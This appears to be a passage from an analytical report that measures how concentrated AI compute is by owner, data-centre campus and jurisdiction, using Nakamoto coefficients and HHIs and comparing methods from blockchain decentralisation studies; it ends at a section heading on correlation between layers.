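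The sample's bias toward American sites affects the regional results more than the campus count. Of the 39 sites in the June table, 35 are in the United States, so American grids predictably dominate. If the June sample covered 44% of the world's compute, the share Epoch AI estimated for September, the tracked sites in PJM, MISO and ERCOT would hold only about a quarter of the world total. Untracked sites in those regions would add an unknown amount.

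Finding more Chinese sites would probably raise the campus count, because the known ones are small. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That comparison is from early November, when Colossus 2 was estimated at 1.112 million H100e, so Horinger has around 78,000.

### Clusters and strained grids

Of the 99 sites covered in late November, 37 were in five American states: 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, projected a similar pattern for electricity. They used language models to extract six large companies' plans from corporate reports, policy documents and news, then forecast the companies' electricity use under three rates of expansion. Fewer than ten regions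 (American states or whole countries) account for nearly two thirds of the demand projected for 2030, so at most about seven of them would be needed for a majority.

Chen and colleagues also compared data-centre demand with each region's generating capacity. They call the ratio the Power Stress Index and treat values above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times. Ireland comes close to 0.5 and Oregon exceeds 0.25, while Virginia, Nebraska and Washington are between 0.2 and 0.3. Texas is below 0.1, although it is one of the largest hubs.

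A region's share of compute does not measure the strain on its grid. Texas has more of the sites in Epoch AI's data than any other state, but it also has a very large power system. Ireland has a small share of the world's compute, but its data centres could use nearly half of the electricity the country generates.

The index has limits as a guide to outages. It leaves out power from neighbouring regions, which matters for Virginia because, as part of PJM, it can draw on power stations in other states. The forecast also covers Apple but not SpaceX, so it misses the largest known AI site. The ratio is a projection for 2030 that depends on assumed growth rates of 15 to 35%.

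Some campuses can generate their own power. Colossus 2 has gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Prometheus is getting two gas plants of its own. If these turbines can run without the grid, counting the sites under their grid region overstates how much compute a grid failure would shut down. But at large sites whose backup generators can't cover the full load, some of the chips would have to stop during a grid failure.

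### When several sites train one model

A single training run can use more than one site. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, though the distances between them aren't public. Developers split runs mainly to get enough power. The largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and are projected to need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, would have less than half of that.

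The usual way to train a model across several sites is to put a full copy at each site and train the copies on different parts of the data. The copies exchange updates at intervals so that each benefits from what the others have learned. Sites used to need very fast connections for this, but companies can use spare optical fibre for longer distances, and newer methods exchange data much less often.

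Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are about 1,070 km apart. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists the Wisconsin site as part of a project called Microsoft AI WAN (a wide-area network connects computers over long distances), and the Atlanta site belongs to the same project. If the two sites can train one model together, they are effectively one facility for that purpose. Counted that way in the June data, they would be the largest facility, with 820,000 H100e, and the coefficient would fall from 8 to 7.

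The two sites still count as separate facilities when assessing the risk from a fire or a local power cut. If one fails, the other has a copy of the model and may be able to continue more slowly. But a fault in the network or the software that coordinates the run could interrupt work at both.

If every owner could connect all its sites, the relevant unit for a training run would be the owner. Grouping the 39 sites in the June table by owner puts Google, Meta and Microsoft on top with a combined 56% of the compute, and lowers the coefficient from 8 to 3.

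## Concentration by jurisdiction

AI compute is more concentrated by country than by company or by site. The United States has more than half of the world's capacity on every available estimate, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 1. The coefficient is higher when researchers count data-centre locations instead of capacity, and it rises to 5 if each American state counts as a separate holder. The coefficients and HHIs in this section are new calculations from the sources' figures.

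### An American data centre in Ireland

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Ireland and fills it with Nvidia chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two principles of international law that apply to it. One, the territorial principle, lets a state regulate what happens on its soil. Under it, the chips count as Irish, and Ireland can, for example, inspect the building or cut off its electricity.

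The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they operate, so under this principle the same chips count as American. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. Richardson and colleagues suggest that data-centre operators could also keep records of how AI companies use compute and enforce rules on those companies. But the United States would have to work through the company, because its officials have no authority to enter a building in Ireland. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that laws with this kind of reach can be hard to enforce abroad and that other states may contest them.

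Export control is a third basis. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) discusses "interdependence sovereignty", a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. If American rules require a licence for chips going to Ireland, the United States can block the next shipment, but it has much less control over chips that have already arrived. A block on new chips would still matter soon, because the world's stock can triple in a year, as it did in 2025.

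If the American company sold the data centre to an Irish one, the chips would become Irish by nationality as well as by territory. The United States would still control exports of replacement chips, but it would lose that influence too if the new owner switched to Huawei chips.

Ireland may be able to stop the data centre by cutting the power, and the United States by ordering the company to suspend service. Neither government can keep it running if the other is determined to shut it down. To avoid counting the data centre's chips twice, an analyst has to use the same basis for assigning every chip to a jurisdiction.

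American companies also sell "sovereign" services, which they say give the host country more control. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* surveys those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concludes that they often change how a country depends on these companies. Buying such a service wouldn't necessarily change a data centre's classification from American to Irish.

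### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to map where customers can rent AI chips. In October 2023 they went through the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and listed every cloud region (a cluster of connected data centres in one area). They found 187 regions in 39 countries and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each one offered. They also interviewed ten experts.

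Of the 187 regions, 101 offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, together just under half. Singapore was next with five, which brings the total past half, so the coefficient is 3. The study counts Hong Kong separately from mainland China, and adding its three regions to China's would lower the coefficient to 2.

The result depends heavily on the chip. No region offered the two chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so the table covers the other three.

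| Regions offering | World | United States | China | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five chips | 101 | 22 | 27 | 3 |
| V100 (released in 2017) | 81 | 17 | 19 | 4 |
| A100 (2020) | 48 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| H100 (2023) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

China had the most regions with the old V100, which the United States didn't restrict, but none with the H100, which was under export control from the start. Export controls can't be the whole explanation, because the Netherlands was the only country other than the United States with any H100 regions. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach the American market first.

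The census counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands. None of the interviewees would give numbers, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of each type than regions elsewhere. The census also left out Google's TPUs and the private data centres of companies such as Meta. It is good evidence of where a customer could rent an AI chip in 2023 but much weaker evidence of where most AI compute was.

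### Counting power

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, estimated capacity instead. They wanted to know how much greenhouse gas emissions AI data centres would cause, which depends on where the electricity comes from, so they compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide.

It was hard to tell which data centres were for AI, because public records confirmed it for fairly few and a lack of evidence didn't mean that a data centre did no AI work. Xie and colleagues trained a statistical model on the confirmed cases to learn which features, such as liquid cooling and high power per rack, were associated with AI. They counted uncertain sites in part, weighted by the strength of the evidence. For 2030, they added documented expansion plans and discounted them according to how far along each project was.

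In 2024, the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity, or 67%. By 2030, Xie and colleagues expect it to have 35.3 of 48.5 gigawatts, or 73%. China follows with 2.5 gigawatts and the United Kingdom with 1.4.

The coefficient at the 50% threshold is 1 in both years. On the 2030 figures it would be 2 at a threshold of 75% and 3 at 80%. The three named countries contribute about 5,330 points to the HHI. No other country can have a larger share than the United Kingdom, so the rest can add at most about 55 points, which puts the index between 5,330 and 5,390. That is equivalent to fewer than two countries of equal size.

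These figures are in gigawatts and probably understate the American lead in computing capacity, because many of the chips in China, such as Nvidia's H20, do less computing per watt.

The 2030 estimate depends on plans that may fail. Four campuses, two in Texas and one each in Louisiana and Pennsylvania, account for 10.1 gigawatts. If companies built none of them and everything else went ahead, the United States would still have about 66%.

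### Counting by nationality

A newer census by the same Oxford researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, shows how much the results depend on the basis for assigning compute to a jurisdiction. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") separates three levels: the territory where the compute is, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. The census covered nine cloud providers, including three small European ones, which together had about 70% of the global market.

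According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. The United States hosted 26, China 22 and the members of the European Union a combined 27. The United States and China together hosted only 36% of the regions, so reaching half would take at least one more country, and almost certainly several. Concentration is higher when regions are counted by the operator's nationality. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. On this count the United States alone has 66%, so the coefficient is 1.

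The United States hosts only 26 AI-equipped regions, so at least 61 of the 87 run by American companies are in other countries. American companies therefore run at least 58% of the AI-equipped regions outside the United States. This figure covers only the large cloud companies in the census, and counting smaller local providers would lower it.

Richardson and colleagues looked at a broader set of data centres. They searched for projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 in 123 countries by the third quarter of 2024. The projects include general data centres, supercomputers and clouds, both existing and planned. Their total recorded investment is $360 billion, and the study used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The researchers also tried to establish the nationality of each project's operator.

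| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value. They accounted for all the investment with a known operator in 26 countries, while Chinese companies did so in eight. Most of the Chinese companies' projects by value were in China, and their projects in other countries made up only about 1% of total value.

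The unidentified operators are the main problem. American and Chinese companies together have 53% of the value, so the coefficient by value can't be higher than 2. It would be 1 if American companies ran even a small part of the unidentified 36%, which seems likely, as they have 75% of the value with a known operator. The data don't usefully limit the coefficient by number of projects, because the unidentified 53% could all belong to operators from one country or from a hundred.

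To estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over, Richardson and colleagues added its share of the capacity abroad to the capacity on its own soil. They took the domestic share, 54%, from Synergy Research Group:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

Using the 56% for AI projects instead gives 80%. If American companies ran every project without a named operator, the figure for all data centres would be about 93%. It could also be lower than 76%, because China publishes little about its data centres and American companies probably operate few of them.

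The 76% figure can't be used directly in a list by nationality because it counts compute that is on American soil or has an American operator, so it would include a Chinese company's data centre in Virginia. Synergy's 54% covers all kinds of data centres belonging to the large cloud companies, including those for email and web hosting.

Ownership figures avoid both problems. Epoch AI estimates that the seven largest owners of AI chips, all American, had 78.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The coefficient by nationality is therefore 1 even at a threshold of 75%, and the HHI is at least 6,160.

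### Counting by export control

Compute is most concentrated when grouped by the nationality of the chip designer. In Epoch AI's data, Huawei is the only large designer outside the United States, and all its chips fall within the "China" category, which makes up just over 5% of the total. American companies must therefore have designed at least 94% of the total, which gives an HHI of more than 8,800. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed which chips it used.

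That 94% is the share of compute whose sale the United States could have tried to prevent. It is a poor guide to who can switch the chips off today. Richardson and colleagues rank export controls as the United States' most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, followed by authority over operators. But they expect operators to become more important, partly because other countries may find substitutes for American chips and because operators can enforce rules on chips already installed.

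Taiwan and the Netherlands, like the United States, could block the supply of new AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines needed for the most advanced ones. If either country stopped those exports, production could stall whatever the United States did. A Nakamoto coefficient describes this badly, because each of the three countries may be able to block almost the whole supply on its own.

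### Could missing data change the result?

Smuggled chips, unlisted Chinese sites and projects without a named operator leave gaps in the national figures. These gaps are large compared with China's recorded share but small compared with the American lead.

The US share of the world's AI-oriented capacity in 2024 would fall to half if Xie and colleagues missed 4.6 gigawatts in other countries, as much as all the foreign capacity they found. An omission that large is conceivable, because China discloses so little. For the US share to fall to half in 2030, their projection would have to omit 22 gigawatts abroad, nearly nine times the capacity they expect China to have, which is much harder to believe.

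Smuggling can explain only part of such a gap. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled chips is 1.6 million H100e. If they were all H100s, they would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, or 2.2 gigawatts including the rest of the data centre.

China's own share is much less certain. Smuggled chips could raise it from just over 5% to between 6.5% and 13%. That range matters for studying whether China could train a frontier model, but it doesn't affect the coefficient.

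### Is the United States one holder?

A coefficient of 1 counts the United States as a single decision-maker. That is fair for export licensing, which the federal government controls, but states hold other powers over compute, and Texas used one of them in 2026.

Texas has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that large customers had asked ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to connect 474 gigawatts of demand, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand, set in July 2026, was 91 gigawatts. Many of the requests were probably speculative, and a 2025 state law already required applicants to disclose whether they had made similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

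On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects. Developers would have to disclose their finances, their power and water use, and who owned and controlled each project, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Abbott wanted the state to refuse a connection to anyone who didn't comply. ERCOT postponed a study of how much power it could give its first batch of 250 to 300 large customers, most of them data centres, and said it planned to finish the audit by December.

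The pause had large exceptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that it didn't cover approved data centres already under construction, off-grid ones that generated their own power, or those in parts of Texas that ERCOT doesn't serve. The off-grid exception could be particularly important. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to account for about half of the capacity Texas adds by 2030, though some of those sites may also want a grid connection.

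Abbott's order therefore affected future compute much more than existing compute. Texas also has some power over machines that are already running. When shortages force blackouts, the 2025 law requires grid companies to cut supply to non-critical large customers connected after that year. But this is an emergency measure, and a governor couldn't use it to choose which AI company gets to train a model.

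In July, New York also halted approvals of new data centres for up to a year, according to Utility Dive. In September, the board of Loudoun County in Virginia voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page for DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Even a state may therefore be too large a unit for analysing decisions about land.

Counting American states separately raises the coefficient from 1 to 5 and lowers the HHI from over 5,300 to between roughly 800 and 1,000. Xie and colleagues expect Texas to have 12.1 gigawatts by 2030, followed by Louisiana with 3.8, Pennsylvania with 3.6 and Virginia with 3.0. Those four would have 46% of the world's AI-oriented capacity, and a fifth holder, either China or another American state, would bring the total past half.

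Texas alone would have 25% of the world's capacity, almost as much as all countries outside the United States combined. At a threshold of 20%, the coefficient is therefore 1 whether the holder is the United States or Texas.

The right unit is the one that can make the decision in question by itself. For export licences and orders to American companies abroad, the United States is one holder and the coefficient is 1. For grid connections, the states are a better unit and the coefficient is 5, though someone would have to check whether federal law could override the states.

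### Is the European Union one holder?

The European Union could count as one jurisdiction for rules about what AI models may do, but as 27 for decisions about whether a data centre gets built. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) contrasts the EU, whose AI Act binds all members, with the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law and where the states have made many of the binding rules. EU and national bodies share enforcement of the Act, while permits and electricity connections remain largely national matters.

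If the EU is counted as one holder in the newer Oxford census, it has 27 regions with AI chips, one more than the United States, and the coefficient by territory is exactly 3. If its members are counted separately, the coefficient is probably higher. How the EU is counted makes no difference to a coefficient based on power, because in Xie and colleagues' 2030 figures all countries other than the United States, China and the United Kingdom have 19% between them, so the EU has at most 19%.

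### Should allies count as one bloc?

The case for counting allied countries as one bloc is that they may act together. American companies design most AI chips, but manufacturing them depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands, so an export ban is more effective if all three governments agree to it. If they do, they can reasonably be treated as one decision-maker for that purpose. Many allies also depend on American cloud companies, which could make it hard for them to act independently of the United States.

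Counting allied countries as one holder can change the coefficient considerably. *The geography of AI compute* reports that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, hosted 101 of the 187 cloud regions in the 2023 census. They hosted 52 of the 101 regions in the census that had AI chips. Counting the OECD as one holder lowers the coefficient for regions with AI chips from 3 to 1. But the OECD includes Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey, and it cannot direct how its members use their data centres.

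The argument against counting allied countries as one bloc is that they also try to protect themselves from each other. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership and location. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* describes the Act's aim as effectively keeping non-European providers out of infrastructure for sensitive work. Since the dominant outside providers are American, a measure that combined the EU with the United States would hide the dependence the Act is meant to reduce. Allies also disagree about AI policy. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

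The evidence supports counting allies separately unless they have formally agreed to exercise a power together. Countries can be close defence allies without having a common policy on who may rent chips. A combined figure for the bloc is a useful second calculation, showing how concentrated control of compute would be if the allies did coordinate.

Some allies might form a bloc without the United States. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries outside the American and Chinese "duopoly" pool some compute. They would need enough to fall back on if a foreign supplier cut them off, but wouldn't need to match either power. On Xie and colleagues' 2030 figures, all countries other than the United States and China could together contribute at most 10.7 gigawatts, or 22% of the total. That is four times China's capacity but less than a third of America's.

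Such a pool would raise the HHI from about 5,350 to 5,810, because it would combine many small holders into one large one, and the coefficient would still be 1. But its members would depend less on the United States than before.

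## Ways of combining the layers into one result

At a threshold of 50%, the Nakamoto coefficient for AI compute is 3 for providers, at least 32 for facilities and 1 for jurisdictions. Providers here are chip owners at the end of 2025, facilities are campuses in late 2026, and jurisdictions are countries, measured by AI-oriented power capacity in 2024. The facility figure relies on Epoch AI's central estimate of its directory's coverage.

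An analyst who wants one result for AI compute as a whole can take the lowest of these numbers, average them, report them side by side, or check them against thresholds set in advance. The calculations below use the lower limit of 32 for facilities.

### Taking the lowest coefficient

Srinivasan and Lee rated a blockchain by its lowest coefficient because they assumed that an attacker who can take over any one essential part can compromise the whole system. Brown (2023), in *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum*, paraphrases this as a blockchain being only as decentralised as its least decentralised subsystem. For AI compute, the rule gives:

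$$\min(3, 32, 1) = 1$$

A coefficient can't be lower than 1, so the minimum stays at 1 while one country has a majority, whatever happens to providers or facilities. It would still be 1 if Google, Microsoft and Amazon merged, which would lower the provider coefficient from 3 to 1, or if a thousand equal companies replaced today's owners, which would raise the provider coefficient to 501. The minimum would rise only if the American share fell to half or less, and even then the minimum couldn't exceed 3 unless ownership also became less concentrated.

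This insensitivity is acceptable when a threat needs only one layer. Suppose the US government ordered American companies to stop selling compute to foreign customers. That one order would cut those customers off from American compute however many companies and campuses there were, and averaging in the facility coefficient of 32 would hide this. The minimum also shows which layer would have to improve first. Srinivasan and Lee used it to look for bottlenecks, expecting that once the weakest part of the system improved, another part would become the weakest.

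Srinivasan and Lee examined six parts of Bitcoin and Ethereum: mining, software, developers, exchanges, the location of nodes (the computers that make up the network) and the ownership of coins. Both networks had a minimum score of 1, because most nodes in each ran the same program. They concluded that wider use of alternative programs would raise the score. Harding thought that more programs would make Bitcoin less safe, since small differences between them could split the network. He also objected that some of the six parts have nothing to do with the reasons Bitcoin needs decentralisation. If Harding is right, using the minimum led Srinivasan and Lee to the wrong weakness and a harmful repair.

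The result therefore depends heavily on which parts count as essential, a question Srinivasan and Lee left open. They noted that counting "founder and spokesman" as a part of Ethereum would automatically give it a score of 1. Counting countries would do the same for Bitcoin, because a Chinese crackdown could have compromised most of its mining at the time. Adding another part can lower the minimum but never raise it. For AI compute, leaving out jurisdictions would raise the minimum from 1 to 3. Treating each American state as a separate holder would also raise it to 3, because the jurisdiction coefficient would then be about 5 and providers would be the weakest layer.

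Taking the minimum also assumes that every holder is equally hard to persuade. The US government may not be easier to persuade than Google, Microsoft and Amazon, even though it is one holder and they are three.

### Averages and weights

An average responds to changes in every layer, but different kinds of average give very different results. The table applies three of them to the coefficients for AI compute, first with 32 campuses and then with 64. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three coefficients. The harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so the smallest coefficient has the most weight.

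| Average | With 32 campuses | With 64 campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the facility count, which is the least certain of the three. The mean would also rise if the analyst counted buildings instead of campuses, even if every chip stayed in the same place.

An average of 12 is hard to interpret because it mixes companies, campuses and countries. The provider coefficient of 3 refers to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but the average doesn't refer to any actual group, so nobody could list the 12 holders or work out what they could do together.

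Weights could reflect that some layers matter more than others, but the choice of weights can decide the outcome. The table compares two invented distributions of the same compute, each with 40 equal campuses. In distribution A, ten equal companies own the campuses, which are all in one country. In distribution B, four equal companies own the campuses, which are spread evenly over five countries. The last two columns give the arithmetic mean, first with equal weights and then with jurisdictions weighted twice as heavily as each other layer.

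| Distribution | Provider | Facility | Jurisdiction | Equal weights | Double weight on jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 21 | 1 | 9.33 | 7.25 |
| B | 3 | 21 | 3 | 9.00 | 7.50 |

Distribution A looks less concentrated than B when the layers have equal weights, but more concentrated when jurisdictions count double. The ranking changes when the weight on jurisdictions passes one and a half times the weight on providers. Changing the kind of average can also reverse the ranking. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 5.0 for A and 5.7 for B, which makes B look less concentrated.

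Choosing the weights for AI compute would require deciding how many extra companies make up for losing a country. *Advancing Blockchain Scalability* has a model that allows for such weights, but it leaves for future work whether it is better to spread computers over more data-centre owners or over more countries.

### Brown's index for Ethereum

Brown's index for Ethereum combines 12 dimensions of concentration, and he tried to choose their weights in a principled way. Six dimensions, such as the location of nodes and the division of stake among staking services, have a weight of 1. Concentration among the firms that assemble blocks of transactions has a weight of 0.7, because the network can assemble blocks without them if necessary. Concentration among companies that bundle certain users' transactions has a weight of 0.2, because a user can bypass them.

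These reasons are sensible, but the published formula doesn't put the weights to work. It multiplies each value by its weight and then takes a geometric mean. With values $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and n dimensions, the weights can be separated from the values:

$$\left(\prod_i w_i x_i\right)^{1/n} = \left(\prod_i w_i\right)^{1/n} \times \left(\prod_i x_i\right)^{1/n}$$

The weights only multiply the mean by a constant, so doubling the value for a dimension with a weight of 0.2 raises the mean by as much as doubling one with a weight of 1. The final rescaling by the lowest and highest values doesn't make the heavily weighted dimensions count for more. To have the intended effect, the weights would need to be exponents. Brown's software may have applied them that way, but a reader who checked only the list of weights would not notice the problem.

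Brown calculated one version of the index from Gini coefficients and another from HHIs. Between May and August 2023, Ethereum became less concentrated by the Gini version, which fell from 21% to 14%, but more concentrated by the HHI version, which rose from 7.5% to 10%. Brown warns that a value of the index is meaningful only when compared with its value at other times.

### Where averages are useful

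An average can still help people compare small changes within one system. The Internet Computer is a blockchain network that hosts applications on groups of nodes called subnets. Reviewers of a proposed new subnet check its coefficients for several attributes of the nodes. One review by LaCosta, in *Adjusting Target Topology for Caffeine Scaling*, reports a subnet's coefficients as 5 for node owners, 5 for data centres, 5 for data centre owners and 3 for countries, along with a "Mean Nakamoto" of 4.33. A reader who saw only the mean wouldn't know that countries are the weak point.

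Another of the network's tools averages the logarithms of the coefficients. When the network added three nodes to one subnet, this average rose from 2.8121 to 2.8370, equivalent to an increase in the geometric mean from about 7.0 to 7.1. The average works well enough to choose between two candidate nodes, because everyone uses the same formula and the rest of the subnet stays the same.

An average of logarithms would treat a rise from 32 to 64 campuses as equal to a rise from one country to two. There is no obvious reason to think these changes matter equally.

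### Reporting every layer

Brown's study also reports the 12 dimensions side by side, with four measures for each, which preserves information that the index loses. For example, the United States hosted 34% of one type of Ethereum node and 44% of the other, both above the one-third share that can disrupt the network. The staking service Lido controlled about 30% of the stake but divided the work among 29 independent operators. An analyst can note this beside Lido's share, but an index has to count Lido as either one holder or many.

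The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* dashboard takes a similar approach within a single layer, showing the Nakamoto coefficient, Gini coefficient and entropy of block production separately.

A profile of AI compute could look like this:

| Layer | Holders counted | Date | Largest holder | Coefficient at 10% | Coefficient at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Chip owners | December 2025 | Google, 25% | 1 | 3 |
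| Facility | Campuses | Late 2026 | Colossus 2, about 4% | 4 | At least 32 |
| Jurisdiction | Countries, by territory | 2024 | United States, 67% | 1 | 1 |

If the three largest owners merged, only the provider row would change. A reader can also see that the rows have different dates and that one entry is a lower limit.

The disadvantage of a profile is that it often can't rank two distributions, because one must be at least as good as the other in every layer and better in at least one. Distribution A has more independent companies and distribution B has more countries, so readers have to choose between them themselves. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a league table, but producing one would require weights that nobody can justify.

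A long profile also makes it easy to pick whichever figure suits an argument. Brown's 12 dimensions and four measures produce 48 numbers. *From Concept to Measurement* suggests a way to keep the list short. It notes that a correct measurement may support only limited conclusions, and it counts geography as relevant to decentralisation only where location affects the nodes' influence or independence. By the same standard, a row belongs in a profile of AI compute only if its author can name something the holders in that row can do.

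### Setting limits in advance

The model in *Advancing Blockchain Scalability* takes a set of limits and looks for a distribution of nodes that meets them. Assmann and Burri designed it for networks like the Internet Computer, which divide their nodes into groups called subnets. An attacker there needs only enough nodes in one subnet, not a large share of the whole network. The model therefore caps how many nodes in a subnet may have the same owner, data centre, data-centre company or country.

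A cap guarantees a minimum coefficient. Suppose a subnet has n nodes and an attacker needs at least a fraction t of them, or tn nodes. If no holder may have more than L nodes, then k holders have at most kL. They can reach tn only if kL is at least tn, so k must be at least tn/L. The number of holders is a whole number, so the result has to be rounded up:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{tn}{L} \right\rceil$$

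In a typical Internet Computer subnet, n is 13 and t is one third, so an attacker needs 4.33 nodes, or five in practice. Dividing 4.33 by the cap on nodes per country and rounding up gives the minimum number of countries those nodes must span. That minimum is five countries with a cap of one node, three with a cap of two, and two with a cap of three.

The formula gives a lower limit on the coefficient, although Assmann and Burri present it as exact. Suppose the cap is two and only one country uses its full allowance, while 11 others have one node each. That country and two others together have four nodes, which is too few, so the coefficient is 4 instead of the 3 that the formula gives. The formula is exact only when enough holders have reached the cap.

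Assmann and Burri also calculated how many more nodes the Internet Computer would have needed for its planned subnets under stricter caps. In September 2023, it had 1,151 nodes in 15 countries. The table shows the results.

| Cap on nodes with the same attribute | Extra nodes needed |
|---|---|
| Three for every attribute | 46 |
| Two for every attribute | 84 |
| One for every attribute except country, where it is two or three | 135 |
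| One for every attribute | 217 |

The strictest option would have required nodes in 28 new countries. The network's community chose the looser limit of three nodes per country in the larger subnets and two in the others. The subnet that LaCosta reviewed has exactly the coefficients that the formula gives for these caps.

### When a network misses its own caps

Agreeing on caps is easier than meeting them. *New Node Provider Proposals*, an undated announcement on the Internet Computer's forum, reported that the network had enough suitable nodes to meet every cap, but the nodes still had to be moved into the right subnets.

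In another forum thread, *Adjustment of IC Target Topology to Increase Subnet Size of Fiduciary*, a participant called Lorimer complained that the subnet that governs the whole network had seven nodes in the United States, although the cap was three per country. Someone replied that a pending change would reduce the number to six and raise the country coefficient from 4 to 5. With 43 nodes, a cap of three guarantees a coefficient of 5, so the subnet was about to reach the intended coefficient with twice the permitted number of American nodes. Lorimer answered that caps and coefficients give different assurances. A cap limits how much the network loses if one country drops out, whereas a coefficient is the number of countries an attacker would need.

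The network also makes deliberate exceptions to its country caps. A 2025 proposal by alexu, on behalf of the DFINITY Foundation, which develops the network, included a Swiss subnet and an American one in which all 13 nodes may be in the same country. The formula gives such a subnet a country coefficient of 1. The Swiss subnet is concentrated on purpose, to serve customers who need their data to stay in Switzerland. The foundation also reported that some large node providers in Switzerland and the United States had little work because of the country caps.

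### Who could cap AI compute?

The same idea can be applied to AI compute with shares instead of nodes. If no holder could have more than 20%, two holders would have at most 40%, so the coefficient at the 50% threshold would be at least 3. All facilities are well below this cap. The providers' coefficient is already 3, but Google has 25% and would have to give up about a million of its 5 million H100e to comply.

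Jurisdictions are much further from the limit. On the 2024 figures, reaching it would require moving 6.4 gigawatts of American capacity abroad, more than all other countries had combined. If nothing moved and the United States built nothing new, the rest of the world would need to add about 32 gigawatts.

The designers of a blockchain can impose caps because they control who joins. On the Internet Computer, prospective node owners identify themselves and submit documents, and the community votes on whether to admit them. The network records each node's location and can roughly check it by timing signals sent to the node. It also assigns each node to a subnet and pays the owner. A node is easy to replace with a similar one elsewhere.

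Nobody has that combination of powers over AI compute. Companies buy chips and build data centres without asking permission from a worldwide network, and nobody can reassign a campus in Texas to another country. Governments have some of the necessary powers, but each covers only part of the problem:

- Merger authorities can stop one large owner from buying another, but merger control doesn't stop Google from building more of its own chips.
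- The United States can use export licences to limit how much compute another country gets, which would tend to raise the American share.
- A state can limit what a company builds on its territory, as Texas did temporarily when it paused new grid connections, but the company may build elsewhere.

Only the United States could directly reduce its own share of frontier AI compute, and it has little reason to do so. Other governments could reduce that share only by adding compute faster than the United States does.

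Customers are better placed to set caps because they can apply them to their own supply. A developer that takes no more than a quarter of its compute from any one provider will keep at least three quarters if one provider cuts it off, but it may have to turn down the cheapest or fastest offer. To meet that cap, Anthropic, which got an estimated 42 to 59% of its compute from two Amazon sites at the end of 2025, would have had to get a great deal of compute from other providers.

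The Internet Computer now also lets customers choose the nodes, their locations and the mix of providers for the subnets described in its *Cloud engines*. Tech.eu's *Beyond the hyperscale cloud* (2026) reports that customers decide which security trade-offs to accept. A customer can spread a subnet over many companies and countries or put all of it in one place.

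## How correlation between layers changes the result

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the United States hosted about two thirds of AI-oriented capacity in 2024. These figures don't show how many of Google's chips are in the United States, or whether Google and Microsoft would be likely to have trouble at the same time. The first question is about correlation between provider and jurisdiction, and the second is about correlation between failures at different providers.

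Correlation can mean overlap, where the same compute belongs to company A and is in country X. It can also mean dependence between failures, where one event disables several holders at once. For example, a faulty software update can disable two companies that run the same software, even if they share no building or country.

### Companies and countries in one table

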